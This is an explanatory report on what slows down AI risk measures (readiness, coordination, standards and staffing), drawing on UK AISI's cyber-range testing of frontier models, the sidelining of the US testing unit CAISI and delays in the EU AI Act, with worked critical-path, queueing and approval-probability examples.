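# Institutional bottlenecks in reducing AI risk: readiness, coordination, standards and staffing

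## AI risk measures and the institutions that carry them out

An AI risk measure is any action meant to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe, such as testing a model before release, auditing its developer or reporting an incident to a regulator. The institution that carries it out needs legal powers, qualified people, agreed testing methods and partners who cooperate. A bottleneck is the step that limits how fast the whole process can go, so speeding up any other step does not make the process finish sooner.

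Government testing of a new model before release is one example of an AI risk measure. From 10 to 13 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, from the American company OpenAI, on a practice network called Zero Energy. The network imitates one at a company with sensitive commercial research, and the model had to break through its defences without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The model broke through in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI launched the model in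 mid-November, and UK AISI published its results on 1 December.

### What a pre-release test needs

UK AISI can test models early because developers choose to share them. That arrangement became less certain in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until US officials had reviewed them. Kelly reported the request in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), relying on unnamed sources who had spoken to Politico. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had also withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1. UK AISI still had some access, however. It had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, and it had GPT-6.2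 Astra in November.

In both countries, access to models rests on agreement rather than law. President Trump set up a voluntary American scheme by executive order on 2 June 2026, under which developers may hand over their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). OpenAI called for compulsory pre-release tests of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* pointed out that such tests would also favour large, well-funded companies, including OpenAI.

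AI risk measures are difficult to carry out. UK AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Even so, a setup error initially gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended, though it did not give them login credentials, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

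Testing also requires agreement on what to measure and what score should cause concern. UK AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, but that level comes from OpenAI's own safety framework. In the United States, the June order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*. A classified threshold can guide officials but is less useful to outside testers or to developers who want to check their own models in advance.

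Finally, someone has to act on the result. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told British organisations, as possible victims, to reassess their resilience. UK AISI had no power to hold the model back. American officials had gone further in the summer, when OpenAI limited the first preview of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to "trusted partners" at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). But test results may not inform the government's decisions. When the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, its own testing unit had apparently examined them only days before, and those evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

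The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, so one agency handles both testing and rule-making. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasted this with AI when it reported that the American AI testing unit had stopped publishing its research.

### Four constraints

Most of what can hold up such a test falls under four constraints: readiness, coordination, standards and staffing. Readiness means having the legal power, a named responsible body and a rehearsed procedure before anyone needs them. If officials start to discuss who may delay a release only after a test produces an alarming result, they have a readiness problem, however good the test was.

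Staffing capacity is the amount of work an institution's qualified staff can finish in a given time, which is different from its headcount or budget. An institution can fill every post and still have nobody who can build a realistic test network or tell a real break-in from a fault in the setup.

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to meet a requirement or how to test whether it has been met. Without one, two competent teams can examine the same model and get results that can't be compared, and a company trying to follow the law may not know whether it has done enough.

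Coordination means that separate bodies share information and match their actions when none of them can command the others. For example, UK AISI cannot order OpenAI to hand over a model or the White House to stop objecting.

The easiest way to tell the constraints apart is to ask what would remove the delay. More money can buy testing time and, more slowly, people. It helps much less where the law gives testers no authority. Transformer argues that funding the American unit at British levels might still not give it the authority to do its job. A standard needs agreement among many parties with different interests, so doubling one party's budget may save little time. A body can also be ready, be well staffed and have a good standard, but still have to wait for a partner.

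In practice the labels overlap. The September dispute looks like a coordination failure between two allied governments, but it is also a readiness gap, because Britain had no legal right to the models. A British law might help with the companies, but it is much less clear whether it would help when Washington has asked those same companies to wait.

### Testing bodies in the United States and Britain

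The US government's AI testing unit is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*) and gave it its current name in 2026.

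CAISSI's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, helping industry write voluntary standards, and working with defence, energy and intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. No developer or federal agency has a legal duty to act on CAISSI's findings.

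UK AISI was founded in 2023 and also has no regulatory powers. But according to Transformer, it has more influence across its own government than CAISSI does, partly because it works with agencies such as the NCSC. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models have listed vulnerabilities found by UK AISI.

Private evaluators work alongside both. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Security firms such as Irregular, which published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, run cyber tests. These evaluators can publish their findings within the terms agreed with the developer, but they have no power to compel anyone.

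### The AI Act's two tracks

The European Union, by contrast, has written binding rules. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, has separate rules for AI models and for uses of AI.

The first track covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models usable for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The company that provides a model has duties that increase with the model's capabilities. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. The rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

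The other track covers high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety part of a regulated product, for example in robot-assisted surgery, or because it has a listed sensitive use. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of such uses. Before sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. The maker often does this itself, but in other cases it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to do the assessment. National market surveillance authorities then police the systems on sale in their countries.

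If one company sells a language model and another builds a recruitment tool on top of it, the first answers to the AI Office for the model and the second answers to a national authority for the tool. An error in hiring decisions might come from the model or the tool, so the two regulators may need to share information to oversee even a single product.

The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. CEN and CENELEC have no enforcement powers, but delays in their committees leave companies and assessors working on high-risk systems unable to rely on this presumption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the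 Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Providers of these models are instead referred to a Code of Practice, which does not carry the same presumption.

The model track depends heavily on the capacity of one central office, while the high-risk track needs standards committees, outside assessors and authorities across 27 countries to be ready at roughly the same time.

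### AI's pace and institutional pace

UK AISI tracks how fast models improve at cybersecurity using a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, at 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Results on METR's software tasks showed a similar doubling time of roughly 4.2 months, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

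In April 2026, UK AISI reported the first model to complete an attack on a cyber range simulating a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had solved Zero Energy, a much better defended range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

European AI rules and standards take years to put in place. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the last of its rules is due to apply in August 2028, after a postponement. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but the first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, 18 months late. If AI models' time horizon doubled every 4.7 months during that delay, it grew about fourteenfold. At the older rate of one doubling every eight months, it grew nearly fivefold. These estimates are so far apart that both should be treated with caution.

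Governments can also move quickly. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework by 3 August 2026, two months after the order, though an official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A voluntary framework avoids much of what slows a law, such as a legislative vote, but developers are free to decline to take part.

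These figures measure performance on particular tests and do not prove that institutions are too slow. After the spring results, it was still unclear whether the acceleration was a new trend or a one-time jump, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* noted. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that apply to public users, so the result provides little direct evidence of the harm that follows a public release. UK AISI treats the scores as a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

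More capable models make some measures obsolete faster than others. A cyber range loses much of its value for ranking new models once they solve it every time. A legal power to demand documents does not lose value this way, nor does the one high-risk standard that has appeared, which covers how a company manages quality and has little to do with how long a hacking task its model can finish. In the Zero Energy case, UK AISI had the model, the staff and a working test in time and ran the evaluation in four days, but it lacked a test hard enough to separate the newest models. The last such test had taken five months to build, slightly longer than one doubling time by AISI's own estimate.

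## Finding the step that holds a measure back

The bottleneck in the Zero Energy test was easy to find, because one organisation did most of the work and knew how long it had taken. Most AI risk measures pass through several organisations, and each sees mainly its own delays. A recruiter will point to unfilled posts, and an engineer will point to the lack of a test method. Both delays can be real even if neither determines when the measure takes effect.

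An analyst can find the step that holds a measure back by listing everything that has to happen between the decision and its effect, timing each step, marking which steps must wait for others, and adding up the longest chain. The analyst can then test the suspected bottleneck by asking what would change if that step went faster.

### Listing and timing the steps

It helps to build the list backwards from the intended effect, such as the first time an unsafe product fails its check and stays off the market. That requires an assessor, a method for the assessor to use, and an official who can refuse the product. Each of those has needs of its own, which also go on the list. A list built forwards from the law tends to stop at the publication of a rule, which may change little until somebody applies it.

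Finding the source of a delay also depends on when implementation starts. Van Meter and Van Horn, in *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), held that it begins only after legislators have passed a law and committed funds, or after a court has ruled. Any delay before then is a delay in deciding, which a faster regulator can't fix. The AI Act took about three years to get from proposal to publication, and blaming the standards committees or the national authorities for those years would lead to the wrong remedy.

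People often overlook the administrative steps. Before a testing unit can run its first test, it may need permission to hire, a budget, a contract for computing power and a secure room. Each of these follows government-wide rules, which exist largely to prevent waste and fraud and can cause delays unrelated to AI.

Each step needs two time estimates, one for how long the work takes and one for how long the result takes to arrive. A security clearance might need two days of an investigator's attention and still arrive after five months. An office that measures only its working time will not notice the months of waiting. A range is safer than a single figure for both estimates, since the people who supply them often want the project to go ahead.

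A step that supposedly must wait for another may not have to. The law sometimes fixes the order, as when a certifier may not begin work until the government has designated it, but in other cases the order is only a habit. For example, an agency that plans to hire testers after a standard is published could perhaps hire them earlier and have them practise on the draft.

### The critical path

Suppose a law requires outside certification of an AI product. The numbers in this example are invented. A committee needs 36 months to write the standard, the government then needs 4 months to cite it officially, and certifiers then need 12 months to certify the first products. Meanwhile, the government takes 12 months to name the authority that will police the market, and the authority takes 18 months to hire its staff. The measure takes effect when both sequences of steps are complete.

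| Step | Waits for | Months needed | Earliest finish | Latest harmless finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | nothing | 36 | month 36 | month 36 | 0 |
| Cite the standard | the standard | 4 | month 40 | month 40 | 0 |
| Certify first products | citation | 12 | month 52 | month 52 | 0 |
| Name the authority | nothing | 12 | month 12 | month 34 | 22 |
| Hire its staff | a named authority | 18 | month 30 | month 52 | 22 |

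The standards chain takes 52 months and the authority chain takes 30. Project planners call the longest chain the critical path. Slack is how long a step can be delayed without moving the final date.

If the authority hires its staff six months faster, it is ready at month 24 but waits 28 months for the first certified products instead of 22, so the measure still takes effect at month 52. Finishing the standard six months sooner would bring the measure forward to month 46.

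A quick way to test whether a step is holding the measure back is to set its time to zero and add up the chains again. With instant hiring, the measure still takes 52 months. With an instant standard, the standards chain shrinks to 16 months, but the authority is not ready until month 30, so this saves 22 months rather than 36. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit in computing.

The chart can be wrong if it leaves out a dependency. Suppose that the authority, once staffed, also has to approve the certifiers before they can start. Certification then has to wait for both the citation at month 40 and the staffed authority at month 30. The total is still 52 months, but the authority's slack falls from 22 months to 10. If hiring runs a year late, the measure now slips by two months, whereas the first chart would have shown no slip. Timing the steps more accurately would not reveal this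 error, because the chart is missing a link between them.

Treating durations as fixed is another simplification. New staff at the authority might help the committee write the standard, in which case early hiring would shorten the critical path after all. Durations are also uncertain, so a chain that is expected to be slightly shorter than the critical path can easily turn out to be longer. If two independent chains each have an even chance of finishing by a certain date, the chance that both finish by then is only one in four.

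### Queues in repeated work

A critical path describes work that happens once, such as setting up a certification scheme. Testing, however, recurs as new models arrive, and a step that takes only days can delay each one by months.

Take a single testing team that can test 10 models a quarter on average, while developers submit 9. On paper the team has capacity to spare. But if the models arrive at random, the average time from submission to result is:

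mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With a capacity of 10 per quarter and arrivals of 9, the time is 1 / (10 − 9), or one quarter. If arrivals rise to 9.5, the time doubles to two quarters. If the team then raises its capacity by 20%, to 12, the time falls by 80%, to 1 / (12 − 9.5), which is 0.4 of a quarter, or about five weeks.

When capacity is 10, the test itself takes a tenth of a quarter, about nine days, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. Random arrivals come in clumps, and the team cannot save idle days from a quiet month for a busy one. The closer the arrival rate is to capacity, the less spare time the team has to clear each clump. Multiplying the arrival rate by the mean time gives the average number of models waiting or being tested, which is 9 in the first case and 19 in the second.

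The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Models arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate that stays below capacity.
- Test times vary widely, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution, with many short tests and a few very long ones.
- One team tests one model at a time, in order of arrival, and no developer withdraws.
- The queue has been running long enough to settle down.

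Real testing departs from all of these assumptions to some degree. If every test took the same time, the wait before testing would halve, and the first case would take 0.55 of a quarter in total. If developers time their launches to match their rivals', more launches arrive together and waits get longer. A queue this close to its limit can also take years to reach its long-run average, so a new testing unit may seem to have enough capacity for its first few quarters. If arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog keeps growing and the wait has no stable average.

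An average also doesn't show how many results miss a deadline, such as the 30 days before release that the American voluntary scheme allows. On the assumptions above, the share of models with a result inside 30 days is 1 − e^(−(capacity − arrivals) × t), where t is 30 days expressed in quarters, about 0.33. The share is 28% in the first case and 15% in the second. Raising capacity to 12 increases it to only 56%. A team that has to report before release therefore needs far more spare capacity than its yearly totals suggest.

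### Approvals and the Oakland case

Some steps can stop a measure altogether. The best-known study of this problem is *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1973), about a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California.

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), part of the US Commerce Department, had $23 million to spend in Oakland and announced that its project would produce 3,000 jobs. The jobs were meant for long-term unemployed people, most of them from racial minorities. The Port of Oakland would build an aircraft maintenance hangar with federal money and lease it to World Airways, which would hire local people. O'Toole (2011) pointed out in a later review, *The EDA in Oakland*, that the money was there, local organisations seemed to be in favour and there appeared to be little conflict.

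Reaching the agreements then took years. World Airways objected to any contract that would let the EDA reclaim money if hiring fell short, and would accept only a hiring plan. A training scheme needed approval from the airline, units of two federal departments, a state department and the EDA. After nearly two years of talks, the federal Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed the scheme in 1968. That year the Port asked the EDA to cover a cost overrun of nearly $5 million. The EDA tried to use the request to win stronger hiring commitments, then refused it in 1969. Contracts for the hangar's architectural plans came only in mid-1971, nearly six years after Congress had authorised the programme. By then the EDA had spent roughly $10 million, and the project had created at most about 100 jobs.

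Pressman and Wildavsky attributed the failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", not to scandal. The main cause was the number of agreements that people had to reach and then keep. They counted 30 decision points, which together required 70 separate clearances.

They then calculated the probability of success. If each of 30 decisions independently has a 95% chance of going the right way, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95 to the power 30, or about 21%. For 70 clearances, it is about 3%. Even if each clearance is 99% certain, the chance of getting all 70 is only about one in two. On this reasoning it is surprising that any federal programme works, a point they made in the book's long subtitle.

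Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, answered that probability theory gives much more hopeful results once the model accounts for how people respond to a refusal. The original calculation assumes that each approval gets only one attempt and that no decision affects any other. Bowen relaxed these assumptions to derive four tactics, and invented numbers give a rough idea of how much each could matter.

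The simplest remedy is to ask again after a refusal. If an official who says no will reconsider once, with the same 95% chance of agreeing, the chance of getting each approval rises to 99.75%. The chance of getting all 30 rises from 21% to about 93%.

Sponsors can also group approvals into packages. If thirty approvals go into six packages, each with a 95% chance of passing, the chance that all six pass is about 74%. This works only if a package is no harder to approve than a single item, and one unpopular item might cause the other four in its package to be rejected.

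A bandwagon forms when early approvals make later ones more likely. If the first 10 of 30 decisions each have a 95% chance of approval, and their success raises the chance for each of the other 20 to 99%, the chance that all 30 are approved is about 49%. In the extreme case, every decision depends on whether one minister supports the programme, and the overall chance is 95% however many approvals are needed.

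The last tactic is to reduce the policy to the parts that need fewer approvals. With ten approvals instead of 30, the chance of getting them all is about 60%, though the resulting programme is smaller.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, went further, finding no empirical basis for the model's probabilities. He concluded that the model fits only one special case of how organisations carry out policy, and that success may even require organisations to depend on one another. O'Toole was also sceptical, describing the theory as fitted to the Oakland story after the event. Yet Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, noted that the idea that more links mean a worse chance of success was still common among policymakers, although researchers had hardly investigated it since Bowen's critique.

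The 21% is therefore a poor forecast for any real measure. The count of approvals is still useful because each one can stall a measure, so a list of steps should include them. Bowen's reply also changes how to interpret the count. If sponsors can try again after a refusal, many approvals will delay a measure more often than they stop it. Suppose a measure needs 30 approvals in sequence, each attempt takes a month, and half of all attempts fail. Every approval eventually comes through, but the chain takes 60 months on average. That is twice as long as it would take without refusals, and the critical path should include the extra months.

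The dispute over British access to American models fits this better than the original sum does. Access had needed only the developer's consent until the White House's September request added a second approval. But the request was to wait, and UK AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

### Capacity, authority, will and knowledge

Once the slow step is known, the next question is why it is slow. The people responsible may lack the capacity to do the work, the authority to put it into effect, the political will to use their powers, or the knowledge of how to do it. These causes look much alike from outside, since in each case nothing happens, but they need different remedies.

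When a team is short of capacity, its work is sound but late, and a backlog builds up. The backlog grows when submissions rise and shrinks when staff join, and routine cases wait about as long as controversial ones. The most direct check is to lend the team a few qualified people for a quarter and see whether it finishes more. If output barely increases, something else is holding the work up.

Where authority is missing, the work gets done but has no effect, as can happen with CAISI's evaluations. One way to check for this is to take a case in which the other side refuses and find out who can overrule it. In Oakland, the EDA had money and staff but no contractual right to take the money back from World Airways, and adding officials would not have given it that right.

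Signs that a measure lacks political will include unused powers, deadlines missed without consequence, and work whose pace follows the attention of ministers and the press more closely than the workload. One test is whether the same government finished a comparable task quickly because someone senior wanted it. The White House completed its voluntary testing framework in two months, so anyone who claims that the American government cannot move faster on a similar task would need to give a specific reason.

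Knowledge is probably lacking when competent people with enough time and power still disagree about the answer, or cannot describe what a finished answer would look like. Extra staff may then just add more opinions. One way to check is to have two teams test the same model separately. If their results differ because they measured different things, they lack an agreed method. UK AISI's mistaken forecast about Zero Energy came from a different gap, in knowledge of what the models could do, and a larger team might well have made the same forecast.

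These causes can produce one another. A government that would prefer an agency not to act can leave its posts unfunded, creating a real capacity shortage that a recruitment drive will not fix for long. Some evidence of whether the shortage is deliberate comes from what the budget-holders funded instead and how they respond to an offer of free help, such as staff on loan from another department. Oakland's training scheme had no training places because a department had used its veto, but a count of places alone would suggest a capacity problem.

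Authority is worth checking first because the legal texts are usually public and a lawyer can read them in a few days. Backlog records then give a fair idea of capacity, and comparing two teams can reveal missing knowledge with moderate effort. Will is the hardest to establish. Officials seldom admit to lacking it, so an observer often infers that it is missing by ruling out the other three, and that conclusion deserves less confidence than the others.

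### "Bottleneck" as an excuse for delay

Once people accept that a step is a bottleneck, waiting for it seems reasonable, so anyone who already wanted to delay a measure can justify the delay by calling a step a bottleneck.

The European debate over postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules shows how hard it can be to separate the two. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that these rules start once standards and other compliance tools were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission's consultations had revealed "critical bottlenecks". Governments were late in designating authorities and assessment bodies, and companies had no harmonised standards, guidance or compliance tools.

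The standards were late, so the bottleneck was real. But a list of shortages does not show which one determines the start date, or which duties could begin without the missing items. An impact assessment might have compared a general postponement with a narrower one. The Commission did not carry out a separate assessment, arguing that its amendments were technical.

The missing standards explain only part of the proposal, which also relaxed duties that have little to do with them. Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understood AI, and providers would no longer have to register certain systems that they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. The Commission estimated that the change to staff training would save businesses €222.75 million a year, more than the €68 million to €204 million from the later dates. It said openly that it wanted to cut costs as well as solve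 implementation problems.

Interest groups disagreed about how the shortage of standards should affect the start of the high-risk rules. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the delay but asked for fixed dates that did not depend on the standards. If the rules cannot start until a standard exists, anyone who prefers to wait has a reason to leave the standard unfinished. The Commission's latest possible start dates limited that incentive but did not remove it. A fixed date removes it, but the rules might then start before companies have a standard to follow.

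A few questions help to distinguish a real bottleneck from an excuse for delay. People who want to remove a bottleneck can usually name who is working on it, how much money is available and when they expect it to be resolved. They also tend to accept an early start on the parts of the measure that do not depend on it. Another useful question is what they would do if the missing standard appeared tomorrow. They may name another obstacle, which may be genuine. In the worked example, everyone would still have to wait until month 30 for the authority's staff, but the chart included that hiring delay and its duration from the beginning. An obstacle that nobody mentioned until the first one was gone needs much stronger evidence.

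## Checking that an institution is ready to act

A missing legal power or an unclear chain of command can stay hidden until an emergency because nobody has tried to use it, whereas a late standard is visible in a work plan long before anyone needs it. Official announcements are a poor guide to readiness, because a government can open a testing centre, give it a mandate and sign agreements with developers, and still find in an emergency that nobody knows who makes the decisions.

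### A checklist and the evidence to ask for

An analyst can check readiness in advance by asking for five things, each of which leaves a document or a record.

| What to check | Evidence to ask for | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power in force | The article of law, its start date and the steps officials can order under it | A power that starts next year, or a voluntary agreement |
| A named body | The legal act that names it and the name of the person in charge | A draft law, or two bodies that both claim the task |
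| Access to models | The date on which testers received the last major model, set against its release date | A signed agreement with no record of a delivery |
| A decision-maker who must hear the findings | The post, the deadline for a reply and a past case in which findings reached the decision | A briefing that officials may skip |
| A written and rehearsed response | The procedure, the report of the last exercise and the list of repairs since then | A plan that nobody has tried |

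The start date of a legal power is easy to overlook, because legislators often impose a duty a year or more before enforcement begins. It also helps to find out the mildest and harshest steps officials can order. If they can only shut a product down, they may hesitate to act on a moderate risk, or shut the product down when a warning would have been enough.

A government's testers may have access to a model while the agency that has to protect hospitals or power stations from it does not, so a readiness check needs to cover access at each agency that will have to act.

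A readiness check should establish whether ministers must see the test results before they decide, and whether they must give a written reason if they go against them. Ministers need not be required to follow the results, because they also weigh trade, diplomacy and defence, and may have good reasons to overrule the testers.

Rehearsals help only if someone fixes the problems they expose. In October 2016, British officials rehearsed their response to an influenza pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Much of the recommended work was still unfinished when COVID-19 arrived, and the public inquiry later criticised the government for having prepared mainly for influenza. An analyst should therefore ask what changed after the last exercise and whether the next one will cover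 a different emergency.

### The American response to Mythos

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos in spring 2026, the US government already had a body nominally responsible for tracking and testing advanced models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had given much of this work to CAISI. But the plan only recommended these tasks and did not legally require any agency to do them.

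The AI model Mythos could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help. In the days after its release, the White House hastily formed a task force from several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model. Any advice it gave to power companies or hospitals during that time had to rely on other people's findings.

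On the checklist, the government had a named body but had to improvise its response, and access varied by agency. The Institute for Progress argued that this happened despite more than a year of warning. It was arguing for a larger CAISI budget, so it had a reason to stress how unprepared the government was, but CISA's lack of access is a problem regardless of the budget. Improvising also has advantages, since a task force that meets within days is quick by government standards and can include whoever turns out to be useful. But it has to start by finding out who has the model and who can order what.

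US officials already had a legal power that could stop an AI model quickly, so lack of power was not the main difficulty. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut access to two models, Mythos and Fable, on 12 June to comply with a US national-security order. The order imposed export controls, which the Commerce Department can use to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. These controls were not designed for managing AI releases, and using them caused friction with allies. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, objected that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

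The weakest point was the link between the testers and the decision-makers. Transformer, citing Politico, listed seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded: the national cyber director, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, the under secretary in charge of export controls, and three members of the White House staff. None worked at CAISI. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while a White House economic official pushed for terms more favorable to industry. CAISI also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

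No rule connected CAISI's evaluations to the order its parent department issued. Requiring the officials to hear the findings might not have changed the outcome, since they disagreed about more than technical facts, but it would have left a record of what the testers found and why the officials set it aside. Without that record, an outsider can't tell whether the officials ignored the evaluations or read them and gave other considerations more weight.

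### CAISI loses its director and stops publishing

CAISI lacked stable leadership throughout this period. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, the standards institute that contains CAISI, has also served as CAISI's acting director.

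In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The executive order on voluntary testing followed on 2 June. About a week later, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. A national-security memo from the same period mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI. Some people in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

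CAISI kept testing models internally during the halt in publishing, but the public could no longer see that work and other researchers could no longer check it. The halt was supposed to last while officials implemented the order. The White House finished its testing framework by 3 August, and Congress began asking about the missing reports that month. By 8 November, CAISI had still not resumed publishing, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

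In March, CAISI was publishing its assessments and had signed testing agreements with two leading developers. By mid-June the publications had stopped and the White House had removed a director. A readiness check can go out of date within weeks if only custom protects the arrangements it describes, so an assessor should also ask who could undo each arrangement and how quickly.

A law is the usual protection. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, noted that no statute authorises CAISI and asked Congress to pass one, partly to protect the unit's mission from political turnover. The proposal was aimed at future administrations, but a statute would also limit the present one. One bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing tasks into law and order a study of moving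 it out of NIST. The bill would make the unit harder to sideline, but it is less clear that it would get the unit's findings to the people who make decisions about a model.

### Independence and influence

In the autumn the administration reportedly planned to close that distance in another way, by moving three senior officials of CAISSI, as the unit was by then called, to the White House. CNA, relaying a report by The Information, said on 12 October that the three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Two former government officials later told the Associated Press that the unit's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources.

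Critics fear that political staff will alter or mute the unit's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also saw a broader shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter. In his view, this brings secrecy and executive discretion, and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An informal reporting line makes such concerns harder to settle, because the rules on who may change a report before it is passed on need not be written down. Even without an order, testers who know which answer their superiors want may choose milder wording or leave out a doubtful result.

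Supporters of the move can point to June, when CAISI was at a distance from the White House and had little influence. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why CAISI's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions about AI. Being closer might also bring CAISI, which receives about $10 million a year, more prominence and perhaps more money.

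British experience suggests that testers can be close to government and still publish unwelcome findings. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. Yet the institute published its Zero Energy results within weeks of the test. Those results were unwelcome news about an American company's product and did not embarrass the British government, so publishing a finding against a British policy would be stronger evidence of the institute's independence.

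A detail in CNA's account weakens the case for influence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the unit six months earlier, around April. If they accepted, CAISI was already connected to the White House when officials made the June decisions largely without it, and one of its two new managers was among those who stopped its reports. The invitation may have led to little in practice, so this is suggestive at most. There will be better evidence of influence if the officials who next restrict a model can say what the unit found and when they read it. If the unit starts publishing again, that would answer part of the critics' case.

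### The AI Office before and after August 2026

The AI Act gave the European Commission legal powers that CAISSI lacks, but they took effect only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. During that year, for example, providers of general-purpose models had to tell the Commission when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models, and had to assess and reduce its risks.

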